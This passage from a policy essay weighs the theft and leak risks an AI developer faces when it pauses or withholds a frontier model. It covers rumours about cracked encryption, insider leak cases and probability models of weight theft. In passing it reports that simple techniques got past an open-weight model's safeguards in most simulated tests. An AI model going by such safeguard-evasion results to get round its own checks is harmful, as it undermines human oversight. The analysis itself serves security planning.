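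By then a much worse rumour was spreading. An app developer wrote on 28 November that an AI company had reportedly cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people. Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claim. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, formerly of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the situation had become "a clown show" because of the AI companies' silence.

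An intelligence service could probably judge these rumours better than the public. It might know who attended the workshop, who spoke to Aaronson and which researchers had suddenly stopped discussing their work. It could use even a muddled rumour to work out whom to watch.

Anyone who learns that a company is withholding a result also has reason to think it is dangerous if the company usually publishes harmless ones. In July Anthropic had published attacks that Mythos Preview found on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which threatened systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

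### Public, silent and private pauses

A developer that pauses can announce the pause and its reasons, announce only the pause, say nothing, or tell only governments. The table shows the same calculation for each choice. Here the rival initially sees a 20 percent chance that the developer has an exceptionally capable model. The likelihoods are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured them.

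| Form of pause | Chance of what the rival sees if the model is exceptional, and if it is not | Rival's belief afterwards | Who else can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, because the model is too capable | 90% and 10% | 69% | Defenders, lawmakers and the public |
| Public, with no reason given | 60% and 20% | 43% | People who know of the pause but not what to prepare for |
| Silent, but with a late release and staff talk | 40% and 20% | 33% | Almost nobody outside the company |
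| Known to governments alone | As for a silent pause, unless an official talks | 33%, or up to 69% after a clear leak | Officials and anyone they brief |

The reason a developer gives for withholding a model can also make theft less attractive. A thief who knew that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release because it behaved unreliably would expect it to be less useful than a model its developer had called too powerful to sell. If a developer gives no reason, rivals have to guess whether the model is dangerously capable, badly behaved or simply late.

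If a developer used a dull explanation to hide an exceptional model and the truth came out, the public would have less reason to believe the developer's next warning, which might be urgent.

A developer with a regular release schedule will find it hard to stay silent, because customers and investors will ask about a missed launch. Employees also notice when a project they were working on disappears. These signs accumulate as the pause goes on, and a rival can combine them. If the rival initially sees a 20 percent chance that the model is exceptional, two independent signs, each twice as likely if the model is exceptional than if it is not, would raise that estimate to 50 percent.

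Telling governments privately why a release is late does not hide the delay, and it means more people know the reason. By the time the companies confirmed the encryption discoveries, those who knew included American agencies, British officials and at least one outside company, Cloudflare. The reported NSA request, if accurate, amounted to a quiet pause in one use of the models. The public heard of it within about a week of the first rumours, although the companies had been making their discoveries over "recent months". Some of the secret may have been kept for much of that time, and the undisclosed methods were still not public on 5 December.

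### Why routine pauses say less

A rival learns little from a pause that would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer pauses for six weeks after every training run, so that a rival would see a pause 90 percent of the time if the new model was exceptional and 80 percent if it was not. A rival that initially saw a 20 percent chance that the model was exceptional would raise its estimate to only about 22 percent after seeing a pause.

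The NSA had been urging organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption for some time, so a rival would have learned almost nothing from another reminder. The new information in its warning was that AI companies had found weaknesses. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, told the reporters that such a statement was "not business as usual".

OpenAI's frequent halts in 2026 may have made its next short halt less revealing. A six-month halt would still stand out, as would a routine review that ran much longer than usual. A developer could reduce this problem by setting a long review period in advance and using all of it even when the tests go well, but each review would then delay harmless models and lose the developer some of its lead.

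Developers that agreed to pause together would also hide which of them had the most dangerous model. Each would have paused because of the agreement, so a rival could not learn much from any one developer's pause. The rival would still learn something from the agreement itself, particularly if the developers had previously opposed a pause.

### What defenders gain from a warning

There is a strong case for warning people about a danger they can do something about. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and finish the most critical systems sooner. Other organisations could start doing the same without being told how the attacks worked. The two companies also noted that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research, so silence might not have kept the weaknesses secret.

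A rough calculation shows how changing encryption sooner could outweigh the added risk of theft. Suppose a thief needs six months to steal a method of attack. An organisation that finishes changing its encryption at the end of 2030, the American government's deadline for the first stage on its most important systems, would be exposed for about 43 months after the theft. If the warning led it to finish by the end of June 2027, that would fall to about one month. Even if the warning made a successful theft 3.5 times as likely, the expected exposure would fall by more than 90 percent.

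With the same numbers, a warning reduces expected exposure only if the organisation finishes replacing its encryption within about 18 months, and many will take longer. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* explains that applications and devices often come with their own cryptography, so an organisation may have to update each one separately. The government's deadline for its remaining systems is 2035. New encryption protects later messages but not those an adversary has already copied.

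This estimate is probably too pessimistic about warnings, because it assumes that an attacker can get the method only by stealing it. If a rival could find the weakness on its own in two years, a developer that said nothing would leave organisations unprepared for that too.

A warning about a withheld model may do less good than the encryption warning. Organisations had a replacement ready for the weak encryption, but no single replacement would protect them from everything a very capable model can do. A developer can make its warning more useful by describing the threat and the defences needed, often without revealing the model's size, test scores or training methods.

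Secrecy also does harm. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft of Anthropic's lattice research, publicly reassured people that it did not threaten major cryptocurrencies. He later asked why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me", according to The Block. Anthropic could have said a week earlier that its upcoming papers posed no danger to systems in use. That would have told a rival very little about the separate weaknesses the company was keeping secret, although people might have asked whether it had found anything else.

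Lawmakers need disclosure to oversee these decisions. Hours before Anthropic published its papers, Representatives James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson requested a classified briefing with OpenAI, Anthropic and federal officials about whether advanced AI could break encryption. Such briefings let elected representatives question a company without its rivals learning everything, but the public cannot use them to check whether a company has paused. The public knows of the NSA's reported request to halt this research only because somebody told a newspaper.

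## Insiders who might leak a withheld model

An employee who wanted to leak a withheld model would have to copy its weights or help an outsider reach them, whereas whoever told a newspaper about the NSA's request only had to talk. Spies might recruit such an employee, or he might act on his own because he objects to the pause. No publicly documented leak of a model had that motive, but the known cases show how insiders have got models and secrets out of AI companies.

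### Two leaks by people who already had copies

In February 2023 Meta began offering the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. Within about a week, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. One person asked Meta to link to the leaked files from its public code page. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained to Meta that its vetting seemed to have been minimal, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), from Hawley's office.

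The person who leaked LLaMA was apparently someone Meta had approved to use it, but nobody has publicly identified them or established their motive. Meta had described LLaMA as a step towards "further democratizing access" to AI research. One guess is that the leaker thought they were furthering that aim.

In January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model to Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was one of his company's older models. In a post reproduced by TechBriefly (2024), he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

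The old model still equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most early tests by users. On one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, and VentureBeat noted that GPT-4 was then still the strongest language model on most benchmarks.

The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a copy to its source. Film studios mark the advance copies they send to critics for the same reason. A watermark may deter someone who fears being identified, but it can't undo a leak.

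The copy was also quantised: somebody had stored each weight with less precision to make the files smaller. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but only 35 gigabytes at half a byte. An insider who shrank a two-terabyte model by the same factor could copy it over a 10-gigabit connection in about seven minutes instead of 27. The smaller model would probably lose some ability, but perhaps not enough to matter to a thief.

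RAND counted only two leaks of leading models, one of a Meta model and one of a Mistral model. Both companies had given copies to outsiders, so the leakers already had the files and didn't have to get past either company's security. A developer that withholds a model need not share copies, so a strict pause on release would have prevented both leaks. The developer's own staff, its contractors and any cloud company that stores the weights would still pose a risk.

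### Linwei Ding's year of uploads

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, took documents rather than weights. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

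Ding was still working at Google in December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload, when he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors also said he had an intern use his Google identity card while Ding was in China, so he would appear to be at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. Senators Banks and Grassley had cited the case in April as an example of espionage, but it no longer legally counts as one.

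Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to 11 months and 29 days in prison. The judge thought the sentencing guidelines' range of zero to six months was too lenient, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

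The evidence suggests that Ding acted mainly out of personal ambition. He applied to a Chinese government talent programme and wrote that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing power. But he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads, and anyone seeking state support would have a reason to write that.

Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material. The jury rejected this as a defence, but if the claim was accurate, many other people could have taken the same documents. Ding removed files for nearly a year and may not have needed much skill to do it. In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, though at sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort".

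### The recorder in an OpenAI conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room used by executives. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI hired in July 2025, put it there. Recorders of this type sell for $24, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

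Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. The indictment of 27 October charges him with intercepting oral communications, not with espionage or stealing trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026).

National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that, according to prosecutors, a camera recorded Alfozan checking behind the television on 5 October and security staff found a second, similar device in his bag later that day. Prosecutors later said they had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of which allegedly captured OpenAI meetings. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that these date from throughout September and that he allegedly uploaded some to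 Dropbox. If so, OpenAI found the recorder about two days after it was installed but had missed weeks of earlier recording.

His motive is unclear. Prosecutors say he was often in contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government, and NDTV reports that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyer denies that he has special or covert ties to that government.

In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Alex Tse, the magistrate judge who granted him bail on 24 November, said there was "no spy story" at that point, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer might have such material for his work, so this does not by itself show theft.

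OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A $24 microphone can't copy weights, but it could pick up executives discussing whether to pause, their undisclosed reasons for pausing, what a withheld model can do and who has access to it.

According to a court filing, Alfozan also used an employee AI tool to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Tools that search a company's documents save a spy a lot of work, but they can also record his queries. Prosecutors cite such queries as evidence against Alfozan.

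### The motives behind these cases

| Case | Access | What got out | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Apparently an approved recipient with a copy | The full weights, to everyone | Unknown |
| Mistral, January 2024 | A customer's employee with a copy | Quantised weights of an older model, to everyone | "Over-enthusiastic", according to Mistral's chief executive |
| Ding, 2022–23 | Google engineer | Documents on chips and data-centre software, to his own account | A business of his own, on the available evidence |
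| Alfozan, 2026 (alleged) | OpenAI engineer with no authority to enter the room | Recordings of meetings | Not established |

Bribery, one of the recruitment routes RAND described, has worked at another technology company. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He had given Saudi officials private information about Twitter users in exchange for a watch worth $42,000 and two payments of $100,000, according to Townhall's *A Former Twitter Employee Has Been Convicted of Spying for Saudi Arabia* (2022). A state could pay a hundred times as much for a model and still spend far less than it cost to train.

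Prosecutors have also charged three engineers with conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, and allege that confidential data went to Iran, according to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

No report suggests that any of these people objected to a pause. Fuchs and Hall acted out of political conviction, but they were not protesting a delay. The lack of precedent is only mildly reassuring, because developers have rarely withheld a leading model for long, so few employees have had a pause to oppose.

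### Why someone might leak against a pause

Some people believe that powerful AI is safer or fairer when everyone can study and use it. An employee who believed this would probably publish the weights, as the LLaMA leaker did. The developer would soon notice, but by then any state or criminal group with enough chips could be running the model. This motive is probably rarer inside closed companies than in the field as a whole, since people who feel strongly about openness can work for a developer that publishes its weights.

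An employee might also think that people are dying because of the delay. Around 60 million people die each year. If he believed that releasing the model would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, each month of delay would mean 50,000 preventable deaths to him, and a prison sentence like Ding's would seem minor in comparison.

His estimate would leave out the deaths that a leaked model might cause, and the risk of those deaths may be the reason for the pause. A leak would also be a slow way to save anyone, because new medicines still need trials. If the pause covers only release, the developer can partly answer him by using the model for its own medical research.

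Fear of a monopoly, which was Hall's motive, is most likely to arise when a company keeps its best model for its own use. The company gains an advantage that nobody else can buy, and some staff may suspect that safety is an excuse for withholding the model. They might give it to a rival or another country to restore a balance. Shelving the model would weaken their complaint, since the company would no longer benefit from it. Splitting the keys among independent custodians would also weaken it.

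Employees who own shares in the company have a financial reason to dislike a pause, but usually not to publish a model. Suppose an engineer owns $5 million of shares and expects a long pause to reduce their value to $4 million. Publishing the weights would not recover the lost $1 million, and it would probably reduce the value of his shares further because the company could no longer sell exclusive access to the model. He has a stronger financial reason to sell a copy secretly. The pause would also make a bribe slightly harder to refuse, because he would have less to lose if the company suffered.

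An insider can be loyal to another country with or without a pause, but a pause gives them more time to act and perhaps a better target. Governments can also coerce people who feel no loyalty to them, for example by threatening their relatives. Nationality is a poor guide to who will spy. Hall, for example, was an American who helped the Soviet Union. Alfozan's lawyer has asked people not to make assumptions based on his client's nationality.

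A recruiter could exploit any of these beliefs without sharing them. He might pose as a doctor or an advocate of open models, and the employee might never learn which government received the copy.

### What staff think about slowing down

In 2026 most public dissent at AI companies came from people who wanted to develop AI more slowly. More than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in favour of a slower pace, and some of the people Mills interviewed for Axios wanted training to stop. The OpenAI employees who complained for years about security wanted the company to guard its technology better. A pause would probably please many of these people and make them less likely to leak.

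This evidence shows that many employees support slowing down, but not how many oppose it. People who are content with the current pace have little reason to sign a petition. Opposition might become visible only after a company paused, when people lost projects they cared about or saw their shares fall. Supporting an industry-wide slowdown is also different from supporting a pause by one company while its rivals carry on.

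Even a large majority in favour of the pause wouldn't prevent a leak, because one person can leak a model without persuading anyone else. Suppose 500 people have access to a withheld model and 95 percent of them support the pause, leaving 25 opponents. If each opponent independently had a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the model, the chance that at least one would leak it in a given year is about 22 percent.

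### Leaking weights and reporting a danger

An employee who thinks his company is hiding a danger can report it without copying the model. He might give a regulator or journalist test results, an internal memo or an account of a broken promise. Officials can ask to test the model on the developer's computers to check his claims. Someone who opposes a pause doesn't need to copy the model either. He can, for example, tell lawmakers that the company is withholding a safe and useful model for commercial reasons.

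Reporting can itself do damage, because a memo about what a withheld model can do might help a foreign intelligence service decide to steal it. The choice of recipient therefore matters. But the employee can limit what he discloses, and the developer can still change its plans in response. If he publishes the weights instead, neither he nor the developer can limit who uses them or for what.

Companies have a practical reason to distinguish clearly between safety reports and theft in their rules. Punishing both equally severely may silence people who would have reported a problem while doing little to stop someone who has already decided to steal. A trusted way to object also gives opponents of a pause something to try before they consider leaking the model.

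### How the number of people with access changes the risk

If each of n people has the same independent chance p of leaking a model in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 percent with 500 people and about 2 percent with 20.

| People with access | Yearly risk at 0.01% each | Yearly risk at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
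| 20 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 500 | 5% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 86% |

Nobody has measured the chance that any one insider will leak a model, which depends on how willing they are and how easily they could do it. A rough check suggests that 0.1 percent a year is too high for public leaks in ordinary times. If five developers had each given 500 of their own staff access for three years, that rate would have produced seven or eight leaks, but the two known leaks of leading models apparently came from outside recipients. Staff could still have passed copies to states that kept quiet, and the number of people with access is uncertain.

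The calculation also assumes that people decide independently whether to leak, but an unpopular decision could anger many of them at once. Suppose each person's chance of leaking is 0.01 percent in nine calm years out of ten and 0.91 percent in one bad year, which still averages 0.1 percent. With 500 people, the average yearly risk of at least one leak falls from 39 percent to about 14 percent, but the risk is about 5 percent in a calm year and 99 percent in the bad one. If an unpopular pause creates the bad year, a company's record in calm years is a poor guide to its risk during the pause.

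When a company cuts access from 500 people to 20, the 20 are likely to include the administrators who could most easily copy the files. If each of them had a 0.5 percent chance of leaking the model in a year, the total yearly risk would be about 10 percent rather than 2, still far below the 39 percent with 500 people. The company must also count people who can't reach the weights themselves but could help an outsider get in, as a contractor's employee did with Mythos Preview.

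### Whether tighter controls breed resentment

According to NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because free discussion helps researchers make discoveries. Many researchers come from universities, where scientists discuss their work openly. They may take new restrictions as a sign of distrust, especially if these arrive with a pause they already dislike.

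Resentment would have to be extreme to cancel the benefit of removing access from most people. After a cut from 500 people to 20, each remaining person would have to become about 25 times as likely to leak the model before the total risk returned to 39 percent. Much less resentment could cancel the benefit of controls that leave everyone's access in place. If new monitoring made a willing insider 20 percent less likely to succeed but made staff 30 percent more likely to try, the risk would rise by 4 percent.

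The 480 people who lost access might be angrier than the 20 who kept it. They could no longer copy the weights themselves, but they could tell an outsider how the systems work and who still has access.

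## How theft risk grows with the length of a pause

*When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, a late 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a plan for when AI makes AI research ten times faster. One commenter thought the plan neglected security and said that a developer would by then need "state proof" protection for its weights. The commenter defined this as an 80 to 90 percent chance that theft would fail over two years, even if it were among China's three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year.

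The commenter considered this roughly equivalent to RAND's SL5. SL5 is meant to stop operations that RAND compares to the work of up to 1,000 leading experts spending years on one target, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

Another commenter, jbash, replied that nobody could reasonably expect to protect "a file that's in use" against such an operation for two years. The commenter, who used to work in formal security, thought that RAND had left out many standard spying techniques and that no company would accept the isolation RAND recommends. In jbash's experience, organisations refuse the measures they need and adopt a weak substitute.

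Brundage is more hopeful in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He grants that attackers need to succeed only once and that states can spend enormous sums. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly cost about a billion dollars. He still thinks preventing theft is sometimes worth the cost, and that weights are a good thing to focus on protecting.

Neither side has data that would settle the matter. States have stolen guarded files before. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* notes that Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from background checks on American officials. But we can't tell from one known success how many attempts failed.

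Part of jbash's case is weaker for a shelved model, because nobody is using the file. jbash also argued that adequate security would practically shut a company down and hand its lead to a less careful rival. A developer that has shelved its best model has already accepted some of those consequences.

### From two years to ten

The two-year test can be extended to other lengths of pause if the theft rate is constant. The theft rate is the chance per year that somebody steals the weights, given that nobody has stolen them yet. Let p be the chance of a theft within two years. The weights then have a 1 − p chance of surviving each two-year period, and the chance that somebody steals them within t years is:

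1 − (1 − p)^(t/2)

The table applies this formula to the two ends of the commenter's range. It also includes a two-year risk of 50 percent to illustrate what jbash's pessimism might mean in numbers. Nine months, three years and ten years are the longest periods in Greenblatt's Plans C, B and A, respectively.

| Length of pause | Two-year risk of 10% | Two-year risk of 20% | Two-year risk of 50% |
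|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months | 4% | 8% | 23% |
| Two years | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Three years | 15% | 28% | 65% |
| Ten years | 41% | 67% | 97% |

Security that just passes the test therefore looks adequate for a nine-month pause but poor for a ten-year one. If the risk of theft is 20 percent over two years, the model is more likely than not to be stolen before a ten-year pause ends.

A developer could instead decide how much total risk it will accept and work out the security it needs. If it accepts a 10 percent risk of theft over the whole pause, it can tolerate a theft rate of about 5.1 percent a year for two years, but only 1.05 percent a year for ten. On the two-year test, a ten-year pause needs security that defeats a top-priority operation about 98 percent of the time. A nine-month pause needs only about 76 percent, so a developer could fail the test and still have enough security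 for a short pause.

These figures assume that a state makes the theft a top priority. If there were only a 50 percent chance that it did, the risk from that state would be half as large. Other attackers raise the total. If two states each had an independent 10 percent chance of succeeding over two years, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 19 percent, before counting insiders who act on their own.

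The commenter's range is also a goal for future security. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. That guess is consistent with the Financial Times' report on OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that began a long pause today might therefore start closer to the 50 percent column than to the other two.

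### Attackers who learn and defences that improve

Real theft rates change over time. An intelligence service may need months to recruit someone, more months to enter the network and longer still to find the weights and move them out. A completed theft is almost impossible early in the operation but may be quite likely once only one obstacle remains.

Suppose a theft takes four steps in sequence, each averaging 14 months but varying widely. The chance of completing all four within two years is about 10 percent, as in the first column of the table. The chance is less than 1 percent within nine months and 97 percent within ten years. If persistence works like this, assuming a constant rate overstates the risk of short pauses and greatly understates the risk of long ones.

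But a spy may have started before the pause. If he has already completed three of the four steps, his chance of finishing within nine months is about 48 percent. A developer that moves its weights to new, isolated machines at the start of a pause may undo some of those steps. It can keep undoing them by replacing equipment, changing keys and rotating staff.

Attackers' tools are also improving. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports how Lyptus Research measured the hacking tasks that AI models can complete by the time they would take a human. That time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and reached about three hours with models released in early 2026. If that pace continued, task length would triple over a nine-month pause and grow about 80-fold over three years. The theft rate need not grow nearly as fast, because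 defenders can use similar models to find their own weaknesses first, as OpenAI did in September.

Attackers are also busier. The Cipher Brief cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that China-related hacking activity rose 150 percent in 2024. CrowdStrike counted the activity it observed, so part of the rise may reflect better detection. The figure also doesn't show that a typical attempt became more likely to succeed.

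Defences can improve enough to outweigh all this. Over a long pause, whether the risk of theft is rising or falling matters more than its starting level. In the next table, the second and third rows start from the constant rate in the first row and then change it by 20 percent a year.

| Theft rate | Nine months | Two years | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4% | 10% | 15% | 41% |
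| Rises 20% a year | 4% | 12% | 19% | 78% |
| Falls 20% a year | 4% | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Four steps, started with the pause | Under 1% | 10% | 27% | 97% |

If the rate fell by 20 percent a year forever, the total risk would never exceed about 21 percent, however long the pause lasted. Theft would always remain possible, but the later years would add little to the total. A developer planning a ten-year pause should therefore care at least as much about whether it can keep improving its security as about how good that security is on the first day.

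Over a nine-month pause, a gradual change in either direction makes almost no difference to the risk of theft. The risk depends mainly on the developer's security at the start and on whether spies are already inside.

### What years without a theft would prove

A two-year theft risk of 10 percent can reflect uncertainty about how strong the defences are, as well as luck. Suppose there is a one in six chance that a developer's security is weak, with a 50 percent risk of theft every two years, and that otherwise it is strong, with a 2 percent risk. The average two-year risk is then 10 percent.

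The ten-year risk is then 24 percent, compared with 41 percent at a constant rate. Weak security would probably fail early, so a model that hasn't been stolen after several years probably has strong security. If the developer knew that nobody had stolen the model after four years, the chance that its security was weak would fall from 17 to 5 percent, and the two-year risk of theft would fall from 10 to about 4 percent.

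But a developer usually can't know that nobody has stolen its model. RAND reported that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. If the developer would notice only one theft in five, then after four years without an alarm it should still put the chance that its security is weak at 15 percent, hardly less than at the start. It should also put the chance that a thief already has the model at 13 percent.

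Better detection gives the developer a chance to interrupt a theft, and it also makes a year with no detected theft stronger evidence that none occurred. Without it, a developer may grow more confident each year for no good reason, and may extend a pause or relax expensive controls because nothing seems to have happened.

Even if every theft were detected, it would take decades to show that a developer had passed the two-year test. To rule out a two-year risk of 10 percent or more with the usual 95 percent confidence, the developer would need to go about 57 years under continuous top-priority attack without a theft. Five equally secure developers could pool their experience and do it in a little over 11 years. Nobody could wait that long, so judgements about security have to come mostly from testing individual defences, which can miss a method that only a state would try.

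### What the pause itself adds

A developer that never pauses can also have its best model stolen. If its theft rate matches the first column of the table, it has the same 41 percent chance of at least one theft in ten years as a developer that pauses for all ten. The danger of pausing is therefore better measured by how much pausing changes the risk of theft than by the total risk during the pause.

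If the chance of a theft is 10 percent over two years, it is about 15 percent over three years at the same rate. If withholding the model attracted enough extra attention to double the rate, the three-year chance would rise to 27 percent, so the pause would add 12 points. If the developer shelved the model and halved the rate, the chance would fall to about 8 percent, so the pause would reduce the risk of theft.

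A pause also limits what a thief can steal. Three years into a pause, a thief who breaks in can take only the model the developer had when training stopped. If the developer had kept training, he could take a newer, more capable model, and might keep his access and steal its successors too.

That old model may no longer be worth much. Situational Awareness' 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs* argues that the theft of GPT-4 would matter little, and that the danger lies in the theft of much more capable successors. In data from the research organisation Epoch AI, GPT-4 scored 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. A model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 scored 141. A copy of GPT-4 stolen at its launch in March 2023 would therefore have been worse than a free download within two and a half years, and probably much sooner.

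The risk of theft starts when the weights first exist, which may be months before any announcement, and lasts until they are no longer worth stealing or no copy remains. It can therefore outlast the pause. A developer that resumes training but never releases the old model still has to guard it until others catch up.

### How soon others catch up

A stolen model's value to a criminal depends on the open-weight lag, the time before anyone can download an equally capable model. Most estimates from 2026 put this lag between three and seven months.

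*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Several earlier open-weight flagships were two to six months behind when they came out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, which campaigns for open models.

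The lag seems to be longer for hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months, down from a range of six to ten months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, was about as good at hacking as a closed model from four months earlier, though six months behind in overall ability. By October, the estimate in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* was at the upper end of AISI's range.

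A government that wants to steal a model for its own developers would compare it with what they can build themselves. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General, best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
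| AISI, 2026 | Hacking, two open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, best open-weight model | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | General, Chinese models against American | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |

Real gaps may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months might therefore be seven or eight. The paper also notes that some private results may exaggerate the gap, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly.

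Most of these estimates also count from the date a closed model becomes public. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. When a developer withholds a model, the lead starts months before the public has anything to compare.

Mythos Preview is a direct test of how long a withheld ability stays exclusive. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with open weights in August 2026. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete software exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. In *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, Kumari (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on a set of flaws in Google's Chrome browser,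 and Mythos Preview in 56.

By that measure, the ability became public about four months after Anthropic's announcement, or about six months after its staff began using the model. A 10 percent risk of theft over two years works out to just under 3 percent over six months, and a 50 percent risk works out to 16 percent.

One set of browser flaws isn't enough to show that the two models were equally good at hacking. Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If he counts back from its release, those models date from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous.

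British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, was well behind the leading American models at building exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Training on another model's answers may teach little about a skill that safeguards keep out of those answers. If so, a dangerous skill that nobody sells could stay exclusive longer than general ability.

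### When one developer pauses and when everyone does

If only one developer pauses, its frozen model loses value over time, which limits the harm a theft can do. Suppose the risk of theft over two years is 10 percent, and the thief's own country will match the model seven months into the pause. The chance of a theft in those seven months is about 3 percent, and on average it would happen about halfway through, when half the lead remained. If harm is proportional to the remaining lead, the expected harm is about 1.5 percent of the harm from a theft on the first day.

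The expected harm stops growing after seven months because a thief, who may still steal the model, would gain nothing he couldn't have had anyway. With a 14-month lag, the longest in Epoch AI's record for China, the expected harm would level off at about 3 percent.

If every developer stopped training, nobody would catch up with the withheld model, so a copy stolen in the ninth year would be worth as much as one stolen on the first day. The expected harm would therefore keep growing with the chance of theft.

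| Length of pause | One developer pauses | Every developer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Nine months | 1.5% | 4% |
| Three years | 1.5% | 15% |
| Ten years | 1.5% | 41% |

The percentages are shares of the harm that a theft on the first day would cause. They measure only the harm the theft adds, so they don't show that a pause by one developer is safer overall. When only one developer pauses, harm from theft levels off because other developers have built equally capable models, which may be just as dangerous and may be handled less carefully. A worldwide halt prevents those models from being built.

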